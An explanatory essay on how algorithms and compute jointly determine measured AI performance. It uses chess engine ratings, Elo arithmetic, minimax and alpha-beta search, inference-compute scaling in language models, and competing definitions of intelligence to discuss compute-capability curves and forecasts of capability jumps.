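# How Algorithm and Compute Together Determine Machine Intelligence, and What This Implies for Capability Jumps

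## What do algorithm, compute and intelligence mean in this question?

How well a computer program does a task depends on the method it follows and how much calculation the machine does while following it. People who try to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how these two factors combine. They want to know whether more calculation can make a mediocre program excellent, in which case anyone who can afford the hardware can have an excellent program, or whether someone has to think of a better method first.

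In chess, the effect of compute can be separated from that of the algorithm, because hobbyists have spent decades running the same programs on different machines and recording the results. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) uses such games to compile a rating list. One edition, *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020), includes the same program, Stockfish 9, on two processors. It had 3484 rating points on a 3.6 GHz processor and 3444 on an older 2.4 GHz processor. When the two copies played each other over 40 games, with a draw counting half a point, the copy on the faster machine won by 23.5 to 16.5.

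Forty points is a small gap, and the margins of error on the two ratings (roughly 26 and 31 points) are wide enough that luck could explain a good part of it. But ten of the programs in the top fifty entries ran on both machines, and all ten were rated higher on the faster one, by 16 to 62 points. If the machine made no difference, all ten would rate higher on the faster one about once in a thousand tries.

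So how intelligent is Stockfish 9? Both numbers are correct, each for one machine, and a third machine would supply a third number.

### Algorithm and compute

An algorithm is a definite procedure for getting from an input to an output. In a chess program, the input is a position, the output is a move, and the algorithm is whatever in the code determines which continuations to look at, how to score the resulting positions, and when to stop looking. Buying a faster processor doesn't change the algorithm. Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 9 count as different algorithms in this sense, however much code they share.

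Compute is the amount of calculation used. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers. Their compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For game programs, a more natural measure is the number of positions searched, which programmers call nodes. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could calculate 200 million positions per second, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022).

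Processor time is a third measure, and it can be converted into nodes if the machine's speed is known. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* does this for another rating list, whose reference computer searched 9.2 million nodes per second. Games on that list allowed about 4 seconds per move, so each move used 36.8 million nodes. Deep Blue, at three minutes a move, would have searched 36 billion, which is about a thousand times as many, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The comparison is rough because a node is not the same amount of work in every program, so node counts are safest for comparing different runs of the same program.

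Some researchers fix the node count. In part of its work, *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) gave Stockfish 19 exactly 3,000 nodes for each move, so a slow laptop and a fast server would have done the same amount of searching. White still played at two nominal strengths, 1800 and 2000, because a setting limited the program's play to a chosen level. The compute was therefore fixed while the algorithm, in effect, changed, which is the reverse of the Swedish games.

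Memory is a separate resource, but it affects what a given amount of compute can achieve. A chess program keeps a table of positions it has already examined, and a bigger table saves it more repeated work. "Hardware" covers both the processors and the memory. Hardware and time are interchangeable to a fair degree, since a machine half as fast searches about as many positions in twice the time. More time is not an option when an answer has to come quickly, and more chips don't help when each step of a calculation depends on the one before it, because a thousand chips are then no faster than one.

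Neural networks use compute in two ways. Developers use training compute once, to produce the model. Users use inference compute, or test-time compute, each time they run the finished model. For language models, people often measure inference compute in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Within limits, more of one kind of compute can make up for less of the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from a test of reasoning over long documents. Models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed ten times as many inference tokens to match the scores of models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

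When training compute grows, "the same algorithm" means the same training recipe, which produces a different model for each amount of compute. When inference compute grows, it means the same finished model. The chess programs on the Swedish list are like the finished model, because their software is complete and the machine determines how much computation they can do in the time allowed.

### Intelligence as measured performance

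"Intelligence" here means measured performance on a stated range of tasks. This definition is useful because two people can check a system's performance. It leaves out understanding and consciousness. By this definition, Stockfish is intelligent at chess and nothing else.

The definition has to include the range of tasks because more compute can improve a system on some tasks and hardly at all on others. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave leading language models far larger token budgets than usual. Their success on computer-security tasks kept climbing with the budget, and they solved about 8% of those tasks only at 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

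For chess, the yardstick is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It turns results between players into numbers whose differences predict future results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* gives the same figure and notes that the curve flattens at both ends, so even a player 500 or 600 points ahead should expect to concede an occasional draw over ten or twenty games. For the 40-point gap between the two copies of Stockfish 9, the formula gives the faster copy an expected score of 56%. It scored 59%, about one point more than expected over 40 games.

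Only differences between ratings matter on this scale. Adding 1,000 points to everybody would leave every prediction unchanged, so a program with 3,000 points is not "twice as good" as one with 1,500. The formula is also only a model, and actual results can depart from it. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation FIDE, notes that the results of human games had stopped matching the official probabilities. FIDE compressed its whole rating scale in March 2024 to make them match again.

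### The compute–capability curve

AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) uses *h* for the amount of hardware a program runs on and *p* for its measurable performance. Increasing *h* while keeping the algorithm roughly the same gives a function, *p(h)*, whose graph is the algorithm's compute–capability curve. The Swedish list gives two points on the curve for Stockfish 9.

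The AI Security Institute measured a recent language model's time horizon on computer-security work at two levels of compute. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. It was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around 4 hours with 50 million. With twenty times the compute, the model could do tasks about six times as long, even though its weights had not changed.

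How much the curve matters depends on its shape. According to METR (2026), a group that measures what AI agents can do, a single score is a fair description if performance hardly changes with spending, but the description has to take spending into account if performance keeps rising. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) go further in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* and want evaluators to routinely report capability as a function of inference compute. Whether a curve is always the better description is debatable.

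Developers can improve performance either by adding compute, which moves them along the curve for their current algorithm, or by changing the algorithm, which puts them on a different curve.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a hypothetical example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Spending more moves a developer along this curve of performance against training cost, and each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points. If a better method then makes training twice as efficient, the whole curve shifts to the left, and the developer gets 40% for $5 million and 60% for $50 million.

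The same shift looks different to a developer who keeps the budget where it was. On Amodei's numbers a doubling is worth about 6 points (20 × log₁₀ 2), which gives:

| Training budget | Old method | Method twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 26% |
| $10 million | 40% | 46% |
| $100 million | 60% | 66% |

In this example, it would take three or four ideas that each double efficiency to match the effect of a tenfold increase in budget. Amodei reports that leading companies regularly find gains of around 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times, and once in a while about 10 times. The straight line in the example can't continue forever, since it reaches 100% at $10 billion.

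In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown name the two ways of reading a table like this. At a fixed level of performance, the cost falls and more people can afford it, which they call the access effect. At a fixed budget, the same people get a better model, which they call the performance effect.

Amodei measures compute in dollars, so a cheaper chip shifts the curve just as a better algorithm does. If compute is measured in operations, a cheaper chip only lets the buyer move further along the same curve. Using operations therefore avoids confusing hardware improvements with algorithmic ones.

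Real programs also show both kinds of movement. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rates the program Arasan 23.4 on the same two processors as before. It had 3524 points on the faster processor and 3439 on the slower one, so the faster hardware added 85 points. On the slower processor, it rated 202 points higher than an earlier version, Arasan 21.2, so the new algorithm added more than twice as many points as the faster processor. That ratio doesn't generalize, because a different pair of processors would have given a different one.

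Outside such tests, the two movements usually happen together. Amodei observes that when a method gets cheaper, companies tend to spend the savings on training a better model. An outsider who sees performance improve therefore can't easily tell how much came from the better method and how much from the spending.

### Why the shape of the curve matters to forecasters

Suppose a program does intellectual work about as well as a person and costs about as much to run as a person's wages. AI Impacts reasons that if performance rises more than in proportion to hardware, doubling the hardware produces a system that does more than two people's work for the price of two, which already makes it more cost-effective than a human. The owner might keep adding hardware until the system costs as much as 64 people and thinks almost incomparably better than any of them. If performance rises steeply with hardware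 and plenty of hardware is available, the step from human level to far beyond it could be short, but if performance rises only slightly, extra hardware would help little and the next advance would have to wait for a better algorithm.

AI Impacts also raises a complication for this argument. If returns to scale are that good, the first system to match people in value for money may be an enormous one that costs as much as a thousand people and does the work of a thousand, at a time when one person's worth of hardware still gives poor results. That would leave a smaller jump to make when human-level performance becomes cheap. A sudden jump requires the software to arrive late, when the amount of hardware it needs is small compared with what already exists. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes this situation under that name.

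Whether returns look steep also depends on how one measures performance. AI Impacts imagines that each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. Measured in IQ, those returns are only logarithmic. But 20 points above the cleverest human might be enough to settle scientific questions that have defeated thousands of researchers, so the same doubling could produce an explosion when measured in discoveries. Elo has the same limitation as IQ, because it gives the odds between two players but doesn't measure how much beating the other player is worth.

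AI Impacts suggested looking at how existing narrow programs respond to extra hardware. It left open how general intelligence would respond, since nobody then had such a system to measure. Chess programs are among the easiest narrow programs to test.

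## Is an algorithm better described by a level or by a curve?

In a LessWrong comment on Richard Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, one reader argued that intelligence in the familiar sense of IQ isn't a property of the algorithm. It depends on how many operations the machine performs per second, how much memory it has for storing knowledge, and how well the program compresses what it has seen and generalises from it. This contradicts the usual way of talking about AI programs, as if each had a level of intelligence. Loosemore's essay makes a similar but narrower point that limited resources often force a reasoning program to cut its searches short, and its conclusions can depend on exactly where it stops.

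The commenter went further, concluding that a general AI program given more and more processors and storage will eventually become something very like a superintelligence, because its reasoning differs from a person's only in the resources it has.

That doesn't follow, because performance can depend on hardware and still have an upper limit. A hypothetical program whose score is $p(h) = 100(1 - 1/h)$, where $h$ is the number of units of hardware, gets 50 with two units, 90 with ten and 99 with a hundred, but can never exceed 100. The commenter's list also includes the power to generalise, which comes from solving hard algorithmic problems. So performance still depends on the algorithm, which strongly affects how far hardware can raise it.

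### An argument about extra computing time

The commenter used an example from statistics to show how more compute increases intelligence. A program can estimate a probability by simulating a situation many times and counting how often the event happens. With more computing time, it can simulate more cases and get a closer estimate. Another commenter objected that the time needed would grow exponentially, and that adding time and memory can't overcome computational complexity. The reply was that the time grows only linearly, because twice as many cases take twice as long.

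Each of them was right about a different quantity. If the simulated cases are independent, the typical error of the estimate is

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $\sigma$ measures how much they vary. For an event that happens half the time, $\sigma$ is 0.5. A hundred cases give an error of 0.05, ten thousand give 0.005 and a million give 0.0005. The running time is linear in the number of cases. To halve the error, though, the program needs four times as many, and each further correct decimal digit takes a hundred times as many. Someone who measures performance in correct digits therefore sees an exponential cost, on the same machine running the same program.

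Similarly, the gain of 20 IQ points per doubling that AI Impacts imagined would be modest when measured in IQ but perhaps explosive when measured in discoveries. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also leave the question open for AI as a whole in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They reason that progress will be slow if each equal step in capability takes exponentially more compute, but that if capability grows in proportion to compute, it will grow exponentially for as long as compute does.

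The curve is only partly arbitrary. If we measure performance by discoveries instead of IQ, and the new scale ranks systems in the same order, only the curve's steepness changes. A system still needs the same amount of hardware to match a given rival. It is therefore safer to ask how much compute it would take to match a system than how steeply performance rises, at least until everyone agrees on a scale.

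The statistical example also has a limit. The program draws its simulated cases from a model based on real data, so more computing time adds simulated cases but no real ones. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover in a drug trial. With so few patients, the true recovery rate is uncertain by about 5 percentage points. If a program calculates that rate by simulation, ten thousand draws reduce the simulation error to about half a point. A million draws would make the simulation error negligible, but the recovery rate would still be uncertain by about 5 points.

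The first commenter accepted that there was a limit but suggested that a machine might collect its own data, for example from the web. That would raise the limit for some problems, but it wouldn't help much where the missing data have to come from slow physical experiments.

### How definitions of intelligence treat cost

Suppose a program does somewhat better when it is moved to a machine with ten times the compute. Whether it has become more intelligent depends on whose definition of intelligence one uses.

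Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* draws on a catalogue of 71 definitions compiled by the AI researcher Shane Legg. Among those from AI researchers, Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition does not mention resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition is about making the best use of limited resources, including time. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's requires a system to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense space of possibilities.

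Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, write as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment with its own rewards, and $E$ is the set of all such environments a computer could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, and ten extra bits cut the weight to about a thousandth. The result is a single number, a weighted average of performance over every computable task.

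Legg and Hutter's measure gives a level to each combination of program, machine and time limit, so a program considered alone has a curve. The formula looks like the purest version of the idea that intelligence is a level, because it has no term for operations, memory or money. But $\pi$ stands for what the agent does, not for the code behind it. When there is a deadline, the same code may do something different on a faster machine, and it then counts as a different agent with its own score.

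The choice of weights is a separate difficulty. Legg and Hutter motivate the measure by appealing to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes it as a scalar measure of decision-making performance and rejects that appeal. Different weights would give the same agents different scores and might change their ranking.

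In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defines intelligence as a system's optimization power divided by the resources the system needed, or by the earlier optimization that went into building it. Optimization power is how strongly a system steers events towards the outcomes it prefers, and it can be measured in bits. If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is as good as the one the system achieved, the system exerted ten bits of optimization power.

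Dividing optimization power by resources can give the better planner a lower intelligence score. Suppose a planning program exerts 10 bits of optimization on one unit of hardware and 13 bits on ten units. The larger system finds plans that only one in 8,192 could equal, so it is clearly the better planner. But its intelligence is 1.3 bits per unit, about an eighth of the smaller one's. The quotient falls whenever performance grows more slowly than hardware. It may be a fair measure of a design's efficiency, but it would be a poor guide to which system will win a contest.

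Another problem is that dividing a rating by processor speed gives a meaningful result only if the rating scale has a true zero. Elo has none, because only differences between ratings matter. Stockfish 9's two ratings on the Swedish list work out to about 1,435 Elo points per gigahertz on the slower processor and 968 on the faster one, but both figures would change if every rating rose by a thousand points.

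Economists deal with the same problem by separating inputs from output. A production function gives a factory's output for each combination of labour and machinery, so economists can use it to calculate how much another worker or machine would add. *p(h)* is a production function with one input.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to what the system had built in, how much experience it got, and how far the new tasks were from that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and both reach a chess rating of 2000, one after a thousand practice games and the other after a million. They play equally well, but the first is much more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Extra hardware that lets a program learn more from the same thousand games increases both its skill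 and its intelligence, while hardware that only lets it play more practice games increases just its skill.

For forecasting, it seems best to measure performance without factoring in compute, as Legg and Hutter do, and then plot performance against compute. A forecaster can calculate Yudkowsky's quotient at any point on that curve, provided the performance scale has a true zero, but can't recover the curve from a single quotient. Chollet's measure needs a different graph, with experience instead of compute on the horizontal axis.

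### What has to stay fixed

A curve describes an algorithm only if the algorithm stays the same along it. For AI systems that learn, someone has to decide which algorithm is meant. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, face this choice when they compare today's language models with AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no computer can run. They point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture together with its training procedure, and the fair test is the average score over a whole lifetime of learning. Comparing AIXI with a finished language model is fair only if AIXI first receives the same training data.

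The distinction matters just as much outside AIXI. After training, a network that classifies photographs with a single pass through its layers does the same calculation for every photograph, and a faster machine only produces the same labels sooner. Its accuracy on a given set of photographs is therefore a single number. The training method still has a curve, because more training compute would have produced a different network. How good the method is and how good the model is can therefore be questions with different kinds of answers, even when the same software prompts both.

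A trained language model is a less clear-cut case because it can use more or fewer tokens to answer, so it also has its own curve.

AI Impacts lists brains as a possible source of evidence about *p(h)*, since brain size correlates with intelligence to some extent, both among humans and between species. It hadn't reviewed the research on either correlation. Comparisons between species seem the weaker guide. An elephant's brain differs from a human's in wiring as well as size, so comparing them mixes movement along one curve with a jump to another. Human brains are much more similar to one another, but their sizes vary too little for us to learn much from them about what a tenfold increase would do.

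### When one number is enough

Some programs have curves too simple to be worth drawing. An endgame tablebase lists chess positions with only a few pieces left on the board and the result of perfect play from each. A program that looks up its moves there plays perfectly in those positions, and a faster processor only finds the same entry sooner. The program is useless without enough storage for the table, so a graph of its performance against storage is a single step up to perfect play. The program that built the table had to do a great deal of calculation.

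A program that halts after a fixed amount of work behaves much the same way. A chess program that always looks exactly four ply ahead, a ply being one move by one player, plays the same game in half the time on a machine twice as fast. Strong chess programs gain from faster hardware because their programmers wrote them to keep searching until time runs out.

A single number is also enough when the compute budget is fixed. Someone who always plays on the same laptop at the same time limit only needs to know how strong each program is under those conditions. The rating can be misleading when people quote it without saying what hardware it was measured on.

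Even when algorithms have no single level, people can often say which of two is better. If one program outplays another at every compute budget, it is the better program regardless of hardware. If it also always reaches the other's strength with half the compute, "twice as efficient" fully describes the difference. Amodei's example of a training method that halves the compute needed for any given result is a case of this kind. Much ordinary talk about better and worse algorithms is therefore harmless.

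### When two curves cross

It stops being harmless when each algorithm is ahead over part of the range. Here are two invented chess programs. Program A contains a lot of chess knowledge and plays decently almost at once, but gains little from thinking longer. Program B knows less and searches better. With $h$ for the milliseconds of processor time per move, their ratings are

$$R_A = 2000 + 100 \log_{10} h \qquad R_B = 1400 + 300 \log_{10} h$$

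so that each tenfold increase in time adds 100 points to A and 300 to B. The last column uses the Elo formula.

| Time per move | Program A | Program B | B's expected score against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 2000 | 1400 | 3% |
| 10 milliseconds | 2100 | 1700 | 9% |
| 0.1 seconds | 2200 | 2000 | 24% |
| 1 second | 2300 | 2300 | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 2400 | 2600 | 76% |
| 100 seconds | 2500 | 2900 | 91% |

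Which chess program is better depends on the time allowed per move. A is far better at 10 milliseconds, and B is better by an equally wide margin at 100 seconds. An average over all the time budgets in the table would slightly favour A, but only because the table stops at 100 seconds. If it had two more rows for longer budgets, the average would favour B.

A single efficiency figure can't describe the difference either. To play at 2000, A needs one millisecond a move and B needs a hundred, so A is a hundred times as efficient. At 2300 they need the same time. To play at 2600, B needs ten seconds and A needs a thousand, so B is a hundred times as efficient. At 2900 B is ten thousand times as efficient, taking 100 seconds a move where A would take eleven and a half days.

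Changing the yardstick doesn't help either. Any scale that keeps stronger players above weaker ones will show B overtaking A at one second.

Real algorithms cross like this. Insertion sort, a simple way to order a list, takes a number of steps roughly proportional to $n^2$ for a list of $n$ items. Merge sort, which splits the list and merges the sorted pieces, takes a number proportional to $n \log_2 n$, with more overhead per item. Suppose the counts are exactly $n^2$ and $20\,n \log_2 n$. With a budget of 1,000 steps, insertion sort can handle 31 items and merge sort 13. With a million steps, insertion sort can handle 1,000 items and merge sort more than 4,000. The two take the same number of steps at about 143 items. This is why some standard sorting routines use insertion sort on short stretches of a list and then merge the results.

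Researchers normally test new ideas on small budgets because large ones are expensive, which makes AI harder to forecast. A team that tested A and B at 10 milliseconds a move would keep A and might never look at B again. A second test at 100 milliseconds would give them a hint, since A's lead falls from 400 points to 200. They would still have to bet that the trend continues, because two measurements can't rule out a bend in the curve at larger budgets.

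So the LessWrong commenter was right that a program such as B has no level of its own, but it does have its own curve, at least for a given task and kind of machine.

### More than one horizontal axis

A single curve is also a simplification, because *h* lumps processors and memory together. Bigger computers normally have more of both, and *p(h)* describes what happens when the two grow in the usual proportions. Other proportions can give different results. A language model with 70 billion internal numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it won't fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, however fast the card is. The owner can keep most of the model on disk and load it piece by piece, but it will run slowly.

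The number of operations also says nothing about whether they can run at the same time. Genewein and colleagues list two ways to speed up an AI system's internal processing: make each sequence of steps faster, or run more of them side by side. The second option has a limit that the computer architect Gene Amdahl described in the 1960s. If a fraction $s$ of a calculation has to happen one step after another, then $N$ processors speed up the whole by a factor of

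$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

With $s$ at 5%, a thousand processors finish the job about 20 times faster than one, and a million are barely faster than a thousand. Two machines that can do the same number of operations per second may therefore perform very differently on a problem with a deadline if one has a few fast processors and the other has many slow ones.

Performance also depends on data, as the drug trial showed. Once a program has extracted what its data contain, its compute curve stays flat until somebody supplies more data. Anyone who measured the program at that point would conclude that compute doesn't matter, even though more compute might help once the program had fresh data.

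The shape of the curve also depends on which tasks are measured. Genewein and colleagues say that the Legg–Hutter score rises smoothly with compute, given ideal algorithms, while a real system's abilities on particular tasks may be jagged, far above human level on some and below it on others. They expect progress to be uneven in the same way. Smooth overall growth is compatible with sudden jumps on single tasks. For example, a program might fail each of a hundred tasks completely below some threshold of compute and solve it completely above that threshold. If the hundred thresholds are spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude, the average score rises by a steady 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, even though performance on any one task can stay at zero for years and then jump to complete success.

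A fixed test can also miss some of the gain from hardware. AI Impacts notes that part of the gain may come from new kinds of task that were infeasible on smaller machines, but doesn't know how large that part is. A graph of performance on last year's tasks leaves it out because those tasks didn't include any that no machine could attempt at the time.

Several of these complications don't arise in chess. There is one task, the rules specify exactly what each move does, and a finished program can use extra time to search deeper.

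## How does deeper minimax search turn compute into strength?

A chess program needs a rule for choosing a move based on what its search finds. The classic rule is minimax, which picks the move that leaves the program best off if the opponent replies as well as possible. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon worked out how a general-purpose computer could follow this rule. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the resulting design as two functions, one that looks ahead and one that scores positions. Extra compute lets the program look further ahead without changing how it scores positions.

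### Minimax on a small tree

Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores a position by counting material, with a pawn worth 1, a bishop 3 and a queen 9, and adds or subtracts a few tenths for how freely the pieces can move. Positive scores favour White.

| White's move | Score after 1 ply | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest of the three |
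|---|---|---|---|
| A: queen takes a defended pawn | +1.0 | −8.0, +0.9, +1.2 | −8.0 |
| B: knight comes into play | +0.3 | +0.1, +0.2, +0.4 | +0.1 |
| C: rook moves and leaves a bishop undefended | 0.0 | −3.0, −0.1, +0.1 | −3.0 |

A 1-ply search scores the position after each of White's three moves and picks the move with the highest score. That is A, which wins a pawn. A 2-ply search instead scores the nine positions after Black's replies. Black picks the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth −8.0 (Black recaptures, and White has lost a queen for a pawn), B is worth +0.1 and C is worth −3.0. The 2-ply search therefore picks B. Shannon drew a tree of the same shape, in which White's three moves score +1, −7 and −6.

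A third ply could change the decision again. Suppose that when Black's pawn takes the queen, it opens a line that lets White give checkmate. Black would then have to leave the queen and accept losing a pawn, so a 3-ply search would go back to A. The 2-ply search, which considered Black's reply, would have chosen a worse move than the 1-ply search, which ignored it. Deeper search can therefore be better only on average, over many positions.

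For any depth $d$, the value of a position $s$ is

$$V_d(s) = \begin{cases} e(s) & \text{if } d = 0 \text{ or the game is over} \\ \max_{s'} V_{d-1}(s') & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_{s'} V_{d-1}(s') & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ runs over the positions one move later and $e$ is the evaluation function, the rule that scores a position at which the search stops. The lecture notes in UC Irvine's *Minimax and negamax search* (1997) fit the whole procedure into about a dozen lines of code, with the depth as one of its inputs. The same dozen lines run at depth 2 or depth 12.

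Shannon's sample evaluation function adds up material using the usual piece values. It subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move White has in excess of Black's. The king is worth 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. Shannon called the smaller weights rough estimates. A correct evaluation function would need only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss. Real programs use a finer scale, which UC Irvine attributes to their inaccuracy.

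Some games have a known rule that correctly evaluates every position. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, you can calculate whether a position is won or lost from the pile sizes in binary. A program with that rule plays perfectly by looking one ply ahead, and more compute doesn't improve its play. Chess programs benefit from searching deeper because nobody has found such a rule for chess.

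### What each extra ply costs

If every position has $b$ legal moves, where $b$ is called the branching factor, a search to depth $d$ ends in $b^d$ positions, called leaves. Shannon took $b$ to be about 30 in chess, which gives roughly a thousand leaves after one move by each side and a billion after three. At one microsecond per position, which he considered very optimistic, a machine searching three moves by each side would need more than 16 minutes to choose each move.

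With the more usual figure of $b = 35$, one extra ply multiplies the work by 35. Turned round, a machine that can examine $N$ leaves reaches a depth of

$$d = \frac{\log N}{\log b}$$

and multiplying its compute by $k$ adds $\log k / \log b$ plies. A doubling therefore buys $0.301/1.544$, or about 0.2 ply, and a thousandfold increase buys about 1.9.

The branching factor depends on the game, so the same algorithm gains more from the same hardware in some games than in others. Checkers often has as few as three moves to consider, according to UC Irvine, while Go has hundreds.

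| Moves per position | Plies gained by doubling compute | Plies gained by a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (checkers, at its narrowest) | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 35 (chess) | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 200 (Go) | 0.13 | 1.3 |

A machine twice as fast gains a fifth of a ply on average, by finishing one more level on about one move in five. Programs use the extra time through iterative deepening, which means searching to depth 1, then starting again to depth 2, then 3, and so on until time runs out. The repeated work is small, because nearly all the positions are in the last level. At 35 moves per position, all the shallower searches together add about 3%.

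Depth therefore grows with the logarithm of compute, and so would the Elo rating if every ply added the same number of points. The formula doesn't imply equal gains, and only games between programs can test for them.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Minimax as described so far does a lot of unnecessary work. If the program starts with move B in the small tree, it scores all three replies and finds that B guarantees White at least +0.1. It then turns to A and scores the recapture first, at −8.0. Black can therefore hold A to −8.0 or less, so A can't beat B whatever the other two replies are worth, and the program skips them. The first reply to C scores −3.0, so the program skips the other two replies there as well. It has scored five leaves instead of nine and still plays B.

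This is alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score White is already sure of, beta is the score Black is already sure of, and the program abandons any line whose score falls outside that range. How much computation this saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had looked at A, then C, then B, and had tried Black's strongest reply last each time, it would have scored all nine leaves.

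With the best move always first, the number of leaves is

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets round $d/2$ up and down. The Chessprogramming wiki credits the formula to Michael Levin in 1961, and the standard analysis is by Knuth and Moore, in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning* (1975).

The formula counts the leaves the program needs to check for two proofs. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, the program needs one good move at each of White's turns but has to check every reply by Black. Only Black's choices multiply the number of leaves, so this proof takes $b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ leaves when White moves first. To prove that White can get no more than that score, the program needs one good reply at each of Black's turns but has to check every move by White, which takes $b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$ leaves. The two proofs share only the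 leaf reached when both sides play their best moves, so the formula subtracts one to avoid counting it twice. On the small tree, that gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

At 35 moves per position, the saving looks like this:

| Depth in plies | Leaves, plain minimax | Leaves, alpha-beta at its best | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18-fold |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 | about 600-fold |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 | about 21,000-fold |
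| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3,001,249 | about 750,000-fold |

A program plays the same move with or without alpha-beta, provided it breaks ties in the same way. *Control Strategies for Two Player Games* (Abramson, 1986) treats pruning as a speed-up that adds almost nothing to the quality of decisions at a given depth. The speed-up comes entirely from the algorithm. Deep Blue's 36 billion positions for a three-minute move would be enough to search six complete plies with plain minimax, or twelve with perfect pruning. Going from six to twelve through hardware alone would require a machine 35⁶, or nearly two billion, times as fast.

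Alpha-beta is a scale-dependent improvement: it saves a larger factor in large searches than in small ones, whereas Amodei's hypothetical training method halved the compute needed for every result. Alpha-beta also increases the depth gained from faster hardware. With perfect move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work by about $\sqrt{35}$, or 5.9, instead of 35, so doubling compute adds 0.4 ply and a thousandfold increase adds 3.9.

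No program can order moves perfectly, since one that always knew the best move wouldn't have to search, but a rough ordering works very well. Programs try captures early and use the results of each search in iterative deepening to order the moves in the next, deeper one. Several programmers have reported search trees within 50% of the minimum size. Since each extra ply takes 5.9 times the work, a tree 50% larger than the minimum reduces the depth a program can reach with the same compute by less than a quarter of a ply.

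In 1956 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, recommended the idea to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program at IBM, but Bernstein wasn't convinced of its value.

### The horizon and the evaluation function

*Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) notes that a fixed-depth search treats the last positions it reaches as if the game ended there. That depth is the program's horizon. A program that searches 8 plies has no information about a checkmate that takes 10 plies.

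A search that stops at a fixed depth can also choose harmful moves because they delay an unavoidable loss beyond that depth, a problem called the horizon effect. UC Irvine's *Which nodes to search?* (1999) gives an example in which White's pawns have trapped a black bishop, and a white rook needs 8 plies to come round and capture it. Black's best plan is probably to give up the bishop for a pawn at once and rely on three connected pawns of its own. A program that searches 8 plies may instead push one of those pawns to give check. White has to respond, which delays the capture until after the search has stopped, so the bishop appears safe. On the next move the program can do the same with another pawn. It loses the pawns that might have saved the game, and then loses the bishop anyway.

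Searching deeper would fix the error in that position, but any search that stops before the end of the game has a horizon, and it can miss what lies beyond it. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on the checkers program Chinook, described a game against the champion Marion Tinsley in which Chinook was searching 20 moves deep and rated its own position as better. In Futility Closet's retelling, *Looking Ahead* (2022), Chinook made a losing mistake on move 10, Tinsley knew by move 11 that the game was won, and Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find the mistake.

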